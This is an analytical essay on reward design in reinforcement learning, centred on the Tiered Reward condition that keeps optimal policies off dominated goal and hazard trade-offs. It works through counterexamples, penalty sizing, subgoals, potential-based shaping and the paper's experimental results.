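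The theorem doesn't restrict the class of policies, so it applies whether or not the agent may randomise or use memory. It covers only optimal policies, so an agent that is still learning, or that has settled on a suboptimal policy, can follow a dominated one under any reward.

### Three rewards in the same order

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the condition with three rewards, which they call G, R and B. All three have the order that most people would expect, with the hazard below the background and the background below the goal. At γ = 0.9, only reward G meets the condition:

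| Reward | Hazard | Background | Goal | c | Weight on goal, g − c | Weight on hazard, c − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| R | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | 9 | −8 |

Reward R is on the boundary of the condition. Wandering forever receives the same penalty as hitting the hazard at step 1, so R gives no weight to avoiding the hazard. Under reward B, the penalty is 9 for wandering forever and only 1 for hitting the hazard. An agent that is unlikely to reach the goal soon does better by heading for the hazard, because hitting it prevents further penalties.

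The four routes have these values under the three rewards:

| Route | Discounted chance of goal | Discounted chance of hazard | Reward G | Reward R | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.92 |
| Middle route | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −2.89 |
| Detour | 0.59 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −3.69 |
| Slow route | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −3.42 |

Reward G selects the detour, while the faulty rewards R and B select the shortcut. The shortcut is undominated, so neither R nor B selects a dominated policy when all four routes are open. But if the agent can take only the detour or the slow route, B gives the slow route the higher value, although the detour dominates it. The slow route's 10% chance of an accident at step 1 raises its value under B, because an agent that crashes immediately avoids the penalty of 0.9 for each later step.

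Reward R instead allows ties between a dominated policy and one that dominates it. Suppose the 10% of agents that hit the hazard on the middle route wandered forever without hitting it. The new route would dominate the original because it has the same chance of success by every date and no accidents. R gives both routes a value of 0.18, so an agent that maximises R might take either.

### How often the obvious order fails

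To find out how common such failures are, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards with the hazard below the background and the background below the goal. Of these, 905 led to dominated policies, and by the theorem, all 905 must break the three-tier condition.

The experiment shows that the obvious order is not enough and that exceptions are common. The percentage depends on how the numbers are drawn and on the discount factor. For example, if we draw three numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and sort them, the probability that they meet the three-tier condition is 0.75(1 − γ) + 0.25(1 − γ)². This is about 44% at γ = 0.5, 7.8% at γ = 0.9 and 0.75% at γ = 0.99. The probability falls because a more patient agent adds up the background reward over a longer period, so that reward has to be much closer to zero than the other two.

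The 90.5% figure also doesn't measure how often real designers make this mistake, because people don't choose rewards at random. They often set the background reward to exactly zero. Then c is zero at every discount factor, and any negative hazard reward and positive goal reward meet the condition. The percentage could also understate how many of the random rewards are unsafe to reuse. A reward that breaks the condition may select an undominated policy in one task and a dominated policy in another, as reward B does when we close two of the routes.

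### A cost for every step, without discounting

Planning researchers often assign a cost to each step and look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. If the agent can fail, they add a fixed penalty for failure. Minimizing this total does not guarantee an undominated policy, even though it penalizes both delay and failure.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give a small counterexample. Every move costs 5, and failure costs a further 10. A safe policy always reaches the goal in four moves, at a cost of 20. A risky policy reaches a dead end on its first move with probability 0.6. Otherwise, it reaches the goal in five moves, at a cost of 25. The expected cost of the risky policy is

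0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

The planner therefore selects the risky policy, even though it fails more often than not and is slower when it succeeds. The safe policy dominates it at every date. The risky policy receives a smaller total penalty only because its failures happen early, when the agent has been penalized for just one move. Roche and colleagues call this a "failure-seeking bias".

In this example, any penalty above about 11.7 would give the safe policy the higher return. In other tasks that penalty would still be too low. If each step gives a reward of −1 and a crash subtracts a further P, an agent that crashes on its first step gets a return of −(1 + P), which is higher than the return from a safe route of more than 1 + P steps. However large P is, a task can have a shortest safe route longer than that.

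The three-tier condition explains this failure because it requires the hazard reward to be lower than c. With a reward of −1 per step, c is −10 at γ = 0.9, −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999, so the hazard penalty must exceed 10, 100 or 1,000 respectively. Without discounting, c is minus infinity, and no finite penalty is large enough. Discounting gives a guarantee because it keeps the sum of the step penalties finite even on an endless journey.

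*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies how the necessary penalty depends on the task. In its example, the agent starts next to an unsafe state, and the goal is two moves away through a middle state. Each move gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action takes the agent to the middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p, and the other reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, each attempt to reach the goal succeeds with probability 1 − p; otherwise the agent stays there.

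When p is 0, the agent can go straight to the goal at a cost of 2. If entering the unsafe state costs only 1, the best policy is to enter it immediately. Any penalty above 2 makes the agent go to the goal instead. For other values of p, we can compare the costs of the two actions, and the safer one is better only if the penalty exceeds

1 + 1/(1 − p).

This is the expected cost of travelling to the goal through the middle state. It is about 2.7 at p = 0.4, 11 at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99. It has no upper limit, because the expected wait in the middle state grows without limit as p approaches 1.

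Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a general formula for a sufficient penalty. It multiplies the range of the ordinary rewards by the task's "diameter", the longest expected time to finish, and divides the result by its "controllability", which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. They prove that a penalty above this level makes every optimal policy as safe as possible. The level can be higher than necessary, although they describe it as the exact threshold. At p = 0.4, the formula gives a penalty of 10, but anything above 2.7 is enough. Since an agent rarely knows its task's diameter or controllability, their algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far.

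A penalty can make the agent as safe as possible and still leave it with a dominated policy, because the total risk does not include the date of the accident. Take again the version of the middle route on which the hazard strikes at step 4 instead of step 1. It dominates the original, since nothing else differs. With a charge of 1 per step and a penalty of P, the costs are:

- accident at step 1: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + P) = 4.6 + 0.1P
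- accident at step 4: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (4 + P) = 4.9 + 0.1P

The route with the earlier accident has a return 0.3 higher for every finite P, so no penalty corrects the choice, even one that the designer sets for this task. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the route with the later accident has the higher return once the total penalty for entering the hazard exceeds 10, as the three-tier condition requires.

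Even so, an undiscounted step cost often produces sensible behaviour. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, varies the step reward on the textbook grid world, where one exit is worth 1 and the other −1. The lecture notes describe how the best policy changes:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Usually head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to the good exit and risk falling into the bad one |
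| −0.04 | Take a longer and safer way, with a little risk left |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Take no risk, even if this means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

All the negative step rewards in this table break the three-tier condition, but only the largest penalty makes the agent deliberately take the bad exit from most of the squares near it. A designer who tests −0.04 on this grid would see careful behaviour and could easily conclude that the reward is sound. On a larger grid, where the good exit is further away, the same penalty could make the hazard the better choice. With γ = 0.9 and the same two exits, any step reward strictly between −0.1 and 0.1 would meet the condition on a grid of any size. That range includes small positive rewards, because wandering forever at 0.05 per step adds up to only 0.5, less than the 1 for reaching the good exit.

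### Paying once or at every later step

The three-tier condition assumes that the agent receives the goal or hazard reward once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state instead stays there and receives a penalty of C at every step. The discounted total is C/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times as large as a one-time penalty of C.

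If the agent receives both the goal reward and the hazard reward at every later step, the condition changes. The three totals to compare are now

h/(1 − γ), background reward/(1 − γ) and g/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels, so it is sufficient that hazard reward < background reward < goal reward. Rewards R and B both meet this condition, although they fail when the agent receives the final reward only once. When the agent receives the final reward repeatedly under reward B, the detour has a value of −3.69 and the slow route −4.32, so the dominated route no longer has the higher value.

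A reward function that is safe with a single payment can fail with repeated payments. One example, again at γ = 0.9, has a hazard reward of 0.5, a background reward of 0.1 and a goal reward of 2. Wandering forever is worth 1. With single payments, the hazard is worth 0.5 on arrival and the goal 2, so the condition holds. With repeated payments, the hazard is worth 5, so an agent that cannot reach the goal prefers entering the hazard to avoiding it. Whether a reward function is safe can therefore depend on what happens after the agent reaches an absorbing state. A background reward of zero avoids this problem, because both conditions then require only a negative hazard reward and a positive goal reward.

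Thomas and colleagues need a more complicated bound because their agents can earn different rewards in different ordinary states. Their example is a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. The collision is certain, but the car can still collect rewards for speed before it happens. For deterministic tasks in which a doomed agent reaches an unsafe state within K steps, they prove that an optimal policy never enters a doomed state if it can avoid doing so, as long as

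C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴷ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. If ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and K = 10, the cost per step must exceed about 0.11. A designer who charges this amount only once would fall far short, since the equivalent single penalty is about 10.6.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) analyse a single penalty for failure, after which the agent receives nothing more. They prove that, in deterministic systems, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can. The penalty they derive depends on the discount factor γ, the rewards and the longest time T that an agent can survive once failure is unavoidable. It contains the factor 1/γᵀ because a short-sighted agent gives little weight to a distant penalty, so the penalty must be larger to deter it. For T = 10,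 this factor is about 2.9 at γ = 0.9 but 1,024 at γ = 0.5.

The three-tier condition contains no survival time, because all background states give the same reward. An agent that can no longer avoid the hazard receives no more on its way there than an agent that wanders safely. With a constant background reward, the survival time cancels from the formula of Massiani and colleagues, leaving the hazard half of the three-tier condition, which is that the total reward on failing has to be below c. The survival time also cancels from the bound of Thomas and colleagues when r_max and r_min are equal, and the bound then requires only that −C is below the background reward. The simple condition therefore depends on the uniform background as well as on the one-time reward. A task with bonuses for partial progress needs more tiers and larger gaps between them.

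### How large should the penalty be?

A designer who meets the condition still has to decide how bad the hazard is. With γ = 0.9, a background reward of 0 and a goal reward of 1, let the hazard reward be −P. The shortcut is worth 0.72 − 0.2P, and the detour is worth 0.59 whatever P is. The two are equal when

P = (0.72 − 0.59049)/0.2 ≈ 0.65.

The agent takes the shortcut if the penalty is lower and the detour if it is higher:

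| Route | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Middle route | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Detour | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Slow route | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Every positive penalty meets the condition, so the guarantee holds whether the penalty is above or below 0.65. The guarantee only ensures that the agent doesn't take the slow route. The choice between a 20% risk of an accident and a four-step delay still depends on the penalty the designer sets.

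The guarantee that an agent never follows a dominated policy is compatible with very different attitudes to risk. Suppose the shortcut still takes two steps but has a different probability of hitting the hazard at step 1. With a penalty close to zero, the agent would prefer the shortcut to the detour at any risk up to about 34%. With a penalty of a million, it would take the shortcut only if the risk were below about one in three million.

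The effect of the penalty also depends on the rest of the reward function. Suppose the designer adds a charge of 0.05 per step to hurry the agent along. Wandering forever is now worth −0.5, and reaching the goal at once is worth 1.5 more. To keep the agent indifferent between the shortcut and the detour, the weight on the hazard must rise in proportion, to about 0.97, so the penalty must rise from 0.65 to 1.47. If the designer had chosen a penalty of 1 to make the agent take the detour, adding the charge would switch it to the shortcut.

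The discount factor has a similar effect. With a background reward of 0 and a goal reward of 1, the agent switches routes at a penalty of 4γ − 5γ⁵, which is 1.56 at γ = 0.8 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95, it is slightly below zero, so the agent takes the detour under every penalty. Some designers choose γ for technical reasons, such as making learning more stable, and may unintentionally change how the agent weighs speed against avoiding hazards.

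Stating the largest acceptable risk is often more natural than choosing a penalty. Massiani and colleagues show that penalties alone are poorly suited to such limits. In their example, an agent can stay safe or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. The best policy within the risk limit takes the rewarding action with probability 0.1. This policy is optimal only if the penalty is exactly 10, but then every other probability from 0 to 1 is optimal too. A learning algorithm could therefore settle on any of them, including a probability of 1, which makes failure certain.

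A designer who will accept a 10% risk of hitting the hazard faces the same problem with the four routes. The agent takes the shortcut, which has a 20% risk, until the penalty reaches 0.65, and above that it takes the detour, which has no risk. At 0.65, it is indifferent between the shortcut, the detour and every random choice between the two. The middle route has a 10% risk and is undominated, but no penalty selects it.

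## Does the guarantee extend to subgoals, and do agents learn faster?

With three tiers, an agent receives the same reward in every ordinary state, so the reward tells it nothing about whether it is making progress. Designers often know more than that. If the goal is behind a locked door, for example, an agent that has the key is better off than one that doesn't. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a Tiered Reward for any number of tiers k, where tier k is the goal and tier 1 contains the worst states. The rewards must satisfy

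r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < rₖ/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0.

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues set the goal reward to 0 and calculate the reward for each lower tier with the rule rᵢ = rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ) − δ, where δ is a small positive number. With four tiers, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the rewards are 0 for the goal, −1 for tier 3, −11 for tier 2 and −111 for tier 1. The agent receives the reward of its current tier at every step, so the penalty per step in tiers 1 and 2 is roughly ten times that of the tier above.

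Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent in any tier treats all higher tiers as goals and all lower ones as obstacles, and therefore moves up the tiers without falling back. They get this by applying the three-tier theorem with the agent's current tier as the background. The rewards satisfy the theorem's inequality, but the theorem also assumes that nothing more happens after the agent reaches a goal or an obstacle. An agent that enters tier 3 keeps collecting rewards, and these affect whether entering was worthwhile.

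### Settling for a subgoal

Suppose an agent starts in tier 2 of the four-tier example. Including the −11 for its starting state, three possible plans have these values:

| Plan | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enters tier 3 at step 1 and stays there forever | −11 − 9 = −20 |
| B | Reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise waits in tier 2 and reaches it at step 2 | −11 − 0.99 = −11.99 |
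| C | Waits in tier 2 and reaches the goal at step 2 | −11 − 9.9 = −20.9 |

If tiers 3 and 4 both counted as goals, A would dominate B, because A is certain to be in one of them by step 1 and B is not. But B has the higher value, which is sensible because A never reaches the real goal. The claim about higher tiers is therefore too strong.

The comparison between A and C is more troubling because the dominated policy has the higher value. C is certain to reach the goal at step 2, A never reaches it, and neither enters tier 1, so C dominates A on the goal and hazard curves. Yet an agent that maximizes value will choose A if these are the only two plans available. The three-tier guarantee therefore does not extend to subgoals. The paper includes neither this calculation nor the comparison of A with B.

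The gaps between the tiers cause the problem. Each tier's reward is below 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above, so a single step in a lower tier is worse than staying in the higher one forever. For example, a robot might have to reach the roof of a building. The designer puts the top floor in tier 3 and the floor below in tier 2, but the only lift to the roof leaves from the lower floor. A robot on the top floor gets −10 if it stays there forever and −1 − 9.9 = −10.9 if it goes down and takes the lift. It therefore stays on the top floor, as it would with any rewards that satisfy the condition.

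Rewarding subgoals can also make an agent take a longer path to the goal. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, study positive rewards for subgoals in tasks without randomness. They find that when the agent can visit each subgoal only once and several sequences of subgoals lead to the goal, these rewards reduce the computation needed to reach the goal, but the agent may miss the shortest path. They also give an example in which the goal is worth 10, a subgoal is worth 100 on every visit, and at γ = 0.9 the agent stays at the subgoal forever, never reaching the goal.

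Tiered Reward avoids that trap because its rewards are never positive. An agent in tier 3 that can reach the goal without dropping to a lower tier always does better by going there than by staying. The robot's problem also disappears if the agent cannot lose progress, as in a game where it keeps every flag it collects. Even then, plan A can beat plan C if tier 3 is a dead end.

### The theorem about time in each tier

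Zhou and colleagues also give a guarantee for all the tiers at once, Theorem 5.5. It compares policies by the probability that the agent has entered each tier by each step, where lower is better for tier 1 and higher is better for the others. According to the theorem, no policy can do at least as well as the optimal one on every tier at every step. As stated, this cannot be right, because the optimal policy does at least as well as itself. The theorem must also require the other policy to be strictly better on at least one tier at some step.

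Even with that condition, it fails for first visits. Suppose an agent in tier 3 can reach the goal at step 2 by either of two routes. The first stays in tier 3 at step 1 and has a value of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The second passes through tier 2 at step 1 and has a value of −1 − 9.9 = −10.9, so the first is optimal. But the second is better by the theorem's test, because only it visits tier 2 and the two routes tie on every other tier.

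The proof works if the probabilities refer to being in a tier at a given step, whether or not for the first time. It writes a policy's value as a sum of these probabilities multiplied by the rewards, and it uses the fact that they add up to 1 at each step. First-visit probabilities do not. Let Dₘ(t) be the extra time that one policy is expected to have spent in tier m by step t, compared with another policy. The difference between their values is

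Σₜ γᵗ(1 − γ) Σₘ (rₘ − r₁)Dₘ(t),

where the inner sum runs over tiers 2 to k. If the first policy has spent at least as much time in each of these tiers at every step, and more in at least one, the difference is positive. This requires only that tier 1 has the lowest reward. The large gaps play no part, and the other rewards could even be in the wrong order.

This corrected theorem is true but rules out very little. More time in one tier means less in another, so a policy can gain time in some tiers above the first, without losing time in the others above it, only by spending less time in tier 1. The theorem therefore doesn't rank policies that never enter tier 1. It doesn't even rule out an agent that stays in tier 3 forever when the goal is one step away, because that agent spends more time in tier 3 than one that goes to the goal.

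A more useful guarantee comes from comparing the probability of being in a given tier *or a better one*. Call this probability Pⱼ(t) for tier j at step t. A policy's value is then

Σₜ γᵗ[r₁ + Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁)Pⱼ(t)],

where j runs from 2 to k. If one policy has at least as high a Pⱼ(t) as another for every tier and every step, and a higher one somewhere, it has a higher value under any rewards that increase from tier to tier. This rules out staying one step from the goal. It assumes that the agent goes on receiving its tier's reward at every step, even in a hazard. If hitting a hazard ends the run after a single payment, the hazard's reward must still be low enough to make the accident worse than wandering forever.

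Plans A and C are incomparable under this test because A is in the better tier at step 1 and C is in the better tier at step 2. That may satisfy the designer who drew up the tiers, but it should not satisfy one who cares only about the goal and the hazard. For that designer, the plans are equal through step 1 and C is better from step 2 on.

### Why subgoals might speed up learning

Zhai and colleagues explain the benefit of subgoals using value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state from the values of its neighbours. With a reward only at the goal, information about the goal spreads back by one step per update. In their example, the goal is 8 steps from the start, so the agent needs 8 updates to find a path to it. With rewards at two subgoals that it must pass on the way, it needs only 3 updates, because the longest distance between one reward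 and the next is 3 steps.

They also trained an agent to play a small version of Pacman with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state and corrects it after every move. Winning was worth 10 and losing −10 throughout. The percentage of games won depended heavily on the other rewards:

| Extra reward | After 1,000 training games | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
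| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 for each food pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 for each food pellet | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 for each food pellet and 1 for surviving each move | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The food rewards made a large difference early in training but hardly any by the end. The survival reward did lasting harm because the agent concentrated on avoiding the ghost instead of eating.

Penalties for each step can also speed up learning by encouraging exploration. If all the estimates start at zero and every move has a negative reward, the actions an agent has already tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. With a reward only at the goal, it wanders at random until it happens to arrive. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) cites a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under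 a goal reward, but grows at most with the number of actions times the square of the number of states under a step penalty. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested whether sending an agent back to its starting point at random helps it explore. On a task where a car must climb out of a valley, the resets made little difference once each step carried a penalty, because exploration was no longer the bottleneck.

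Sowerby and colleagues tested subgoals on a line of 60 states, with one every three states. When every subgoal had a reward of −0.7 and ordinary states had −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, it learned much faster. All these rewards lay between −1 and 1, so rising rewards can speed up learning without the large gaps between rewards that Tiered Reward uses.

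Their comparison of two reward sets on the textbook grid world with lava shows why fast learning and undominated behaviour need separate evidence. The usual rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava, while an optimisation program chose −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Both sets meet the three-tier condition at γ = 0.95, so they carry the same guarantee. But the agent learned faster with the new rewards. Over 100,000 steps, its preferred action was the intended one 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 times with the usual rewards.

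### Tests of Tiered Reward

Zhou and colleagues compare Tiered Reward with two alternatives. The *action penalty* gives −1 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal. *Tier-based shaping* adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the action penalty for each move from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ(s) is the Tiered Reward of s.

In the first task, the Flag Grid, an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. It moves as intended 80% of the time and at random otherwise. The number of flags it holds determines its tier, and the goal is the sixth tier. In 30 runs of Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero, the agent learned fastest with Tiered Reward. It took orders of magnitude longer to learn with tier-based shaping than with the action penalty.

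The poor result for shaping comes more from the starting estimates than from the subgoals. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) restates a known result that shaping has the same effect on the agent's choices as adding the potential to its initial estimates. With six tiers, γ = 0.9 and the δ of 0.1 that Zhou and colleagues used, the potential of a state without flags is −1,111.1. Shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with an estimate of about −1,111 for every action there, although the true values under the action penalty are never below −10. The first action the agent tries turns out far better than estimated, so the agent keeps repeating it. Equivalently, a move that makes no progress earns a shaped reward of about 110.

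Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how sensitive shaping is to this mismatch. They used the exact optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, which is as good a guide as an agent could have. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but when they were 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the run can correct the mismatch without changing the best policy.

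Adding a constant to the potential would not fully fix tier-based shaping on the Flag Grid, however. Adding 1,111.1 removes the bonus for standing still, but the potential at the goal must stay at zero, so entering the goal would then appear to carry a penalty of more than 1,100. Müller and Kudenko warn about this side effect. For estimates that start at zero, their conditions require the potential to lie between −1 and 1 wherever the agent can enter the goal or another final state. A potential built from Tiered Reward has far too wide a range, and a designer who wanted shaping to work would have chosen a different potential.

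Zhou and colleagues noticed that starting the estimates at zero put shaping at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test with every estimate starting at 100,000, which encourages exploration under all three rewards. Tiered Reward still did best, and other discount factors and high starting values gave similar results. This is better evidence, but the comparison with the action penalty is still uneven because Tiered Reward contains information about the flags and the action penalty doesn't. The experiments show that this information helps, but they don't show that the large gaps help, because neither alternative gives evenly spaced rewards for the flags.

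The next tests use three tasks in which a neural network takes an image of the grid as input and is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The agent crosses an open room in EmptyGrid, finds gaps in the walls in FourRooms, and fetches a key to unlock a door in DoorKey. Each task had three tiers and 30 runs per reward. Zhou and colleagues scored the agents with the tasks' original reward. Failure scores zero, and the score for success falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the agent takes longer. Agents trained with Tiered Reward learned fastest on all three tasks, although in FourRooms they started more slowly than those trained with shaping, and the results varied widely from run to run.

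### Adding more tiers

Four further tasks test how the number of tiers affects learning, with 300 runs for each setting:

- **Chain:** a line of 90 states, on which 20% of moves go the wrong way
- **Grid:** a 9-by-9 grid, on which the agent slips sideways 20% of the time
- **Frozen Lake:** a grid with holes, on which only a third of moves go as intended
- **Wall Grid:** a grid with lava and walls that the agent has to go round

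Agents learned faster with more tiers, both with Q-learning and with RMAX, an algorithm that builds a model of the task. Tiered Reward always beat the action penalty and did at least as well as shaping.

In these four tasks, Zhou and colleagues measured how many steps the agent took to reach the goal for the first time. This is a reasonable measure of exploration, but an agent that fell into many holes on the way could still score well. It also doesn't show whether the final policy is dominated.

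Safety deserves a separate check because the reward rule gives little weight to accidents. With three tiers and a one-time reward for hitting the hazard, the weight on the hazard is δ and the weight on the goal is δ/(1 − γ). Their ratio is 1 − γ whatever δ is, so at γ = 0.9 the agent behaves as if the goal were worth 1, the hazard −0.1 and all other states 0. Among the four routes, it would take the shortcut, with its 20% risk. Following the rule as written therefore produces a rather reckless agent, though a designer can lower the hazard reward without breaking the condition.

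Zhou and colleagues tested PPO with 3, 5, 7 and 9 tiers, and adding tiers had mixed results. In EmptyGrid, learning became faster and steadier with each increase. In DoorKey, 7 and 9 tiers gave similar results, and both were clearly better than 3 or 5. In FourRooms, 5 tiers worked best, and performance fell with more.

They attribute the decline to rounding. Neural networks train more reliably when the rewards are small, so they scaled all the rewards to lie between −1 and 0. With nine tiers, γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, the lowest reward before scaling is about −505 trillion, and the highest below the goal is −5. After scaling, the reward for tier 8 is about −0.00000000000001, which the network can hardly distinguish from zero. To reduce this problem, they set γ to 0.5. The selected values below show the effect:

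| Tier | Original, γ = 0.99 | Scaled, γ = 0.99 | Original, γ = 0.5 | Scaled, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | −9.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −5 | −0.004 |
| 6 | −50,505 | −1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −35 | −0.027 |
| 3 | −5.1 × 10¹⁰ | −0.0001 | −315 | −0.247 |
| 1 | −5.1 × 10¹⁴ | −1 | −1,275 | −1 |

The paper gives the scaled reward for tier 6 at γ = 0.5 as −0.2258. This must be a misprint, because −35/−1,275 is about 0.027 and the reward has to lie between those of the neighbouring tiers.

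Rounding explains the decline less well at γ = 0.5, where even the top tiers differ by about 0.004. The tiers themselves may be part of the cause. In FourRooms, they depend on the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, so a square behind a wall can be in a higher tier than the gap the agent has to go through. Like the robot on the top floor, the agent then has to move to a lower tier before it can reach a higher one, and finer tiers create more places where this happens. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

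A low discount factor also makes distant goals hard to detect. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a formula for the advantage of moving closer to a goal when each step has a penalty of 1. In the simplest case, for an agent d steps away, the advantage of being one step closer is γᵈ⁻¹. At 20 steps, this is 0.83 with γ = 0.99 but only 0.000002 with γ = 0.5. An agent that learns with γ = 0.5 therefore depends on nearby changes of tier to find its way.

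### Adding subgoals without changing the objective

Shaping did badly in these tests, but it has an advantage that Tiered Reward lacks with more than three tiers. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the bonuses along a run cancel out, apart from the potential of the starting state:

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀).

Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best. A designer can start with a three-tier reward that meets the condition, add subgoals through the potential, and keep the guarantee that no optimal policy is dominated on the goal and hazard curves. If an accident ends the run, the potential must also be zero in the hazard. Zhou and colleagues' formula for tier-based shaping does not include this exception, and without it the bonuses would change the penalty for an accident.

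*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) also distinguishes potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy, from plain subgoal bonuses, which may change it. *STO-RL* (2026) uses a language model to order subgoals and builds a potential from the agent's progress and the time elapsed. For runs of at most T steps, it proves that a move without progress always receives a negative bonus if γ is above (T − 1)/T. With a limit of 100 steps, this condition requires γ above 0.99, whereas Zhou and colleagues used 0.5 to keep their rewards within range.

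*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, changes the objective during training by repeatedly raising the reward for progress. It proves that, if the increases are large enough, some optimal policy reaches the furthest achievable stage of the task after a finite number of them. That would deal with an agent that settles for a subgoal, but the result concerns how far the agent gets, not how soon or at what risk.

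*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) accepts a new reward only if the policies that are optimal under it were already optimal under the original one. Among the rewards that pass, it looks for the one from which an agent can learn most easily. If the original reward meets the three-tier condition, this search can improve learning speed without making a dominated policy optimal.

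## Which undominated policies can no such reward select?

With a discount factor of 0.9, no hazard penalty makes the agent take the middle route, although none of the other routes dominates it. A different discount factor doesn't help. Under a three-tier reward, a policy's rank depends only on its discounted chances of reaching the goal and of hitting the hazard:

| Route | Discounted chance of goal | Discounted chance of hazard |
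|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.8γ | 0.2 |
| Middle route | 0.9γ⁴ | 0.1 |
| Detour | γ⁵ | 0 |
| Average of shortcut and detour | 0.4γ + 0.5γ⁵ | 0.1 |

The middle route has the same hazard figure as the average of the other two, so only the goal figures matter. For every γ between 0 and 1,

0.9γ⁴ < 0.4γ + 0.5γ⁵.

The proof starts by dividing both sides by 0.9, which makes the right-hand side an average of γ and γ⁵ with weights 4/9 and 5/9. An average is never below the geometric mean with the same weights, which here is γ^(29/9), or about γ^3.2, and this is larger than γ⁴ because γ is below 1. The middle route is therefore worth less than the average of the shortcut and the detour, and so less than the better of the two. This holds for every hazard penalty, as long as reaching the goal is worth more than wandering forever.

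A lottery policy, which draws a route at random at the start and keeps to it, also produces the average in the table. A coin toss between the shortcut and the detour has the same 10% risk as the middle route, and its successful runs arrive at step 4.2 on average instead of step 5. But it does not dominate the middle route, which has a 0.9 chance of success by step 5. To keep the risk at or below 10%, a lottery over the shortcut and the detour can give the shortcut a probability of at most 0.5, so its chance of success by step 5 is at most 0.4. No other lottery over the four routes matches the middle route's chance either.

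### What a weighted sum can reach

A three-tier reward ranks policies by a weighted sum of two objectives, so the general theory of weighted sums applies. One direction is easy. If policy A dominates policy B and every weight wᵢ is positive, then

Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ(A) − Vᵢ(B)) > 0,

because no term is negative and at least one is positive. B therefore cannot have the highest weighted sum, and any policy that does is Pareto-optimal.

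When a weight is zero, the argument shows only that the winning policy is weakly Pareto optimal. No other policy can be strictly better on every objective, because it would have a higher weighted sum, but the winner may still be dominated. For example, if the detour is closed and all the weight is on avoiding the hazard, the slow route ties for first place with the middle route, which dominates it.

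If the agent cannot randomise, some Pareto-optimal policies do not have the highest weighted sum for any choice of weights. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi with three time slots left before it must recharge. It starts in neighbourhood A, and moving to neighbourhood B takes one slot, so it can give three rides in A, two in B, or one in each. None of these plans dominates another. If rides in A have weight w and rides in B have weight 1 − w, the plan with one ride in each scores 1. It scores at least as high as three rides in A only if w ≤ 1/3, and at least as high as two rides in B only if w ≥ 1/2, so no weights select it.

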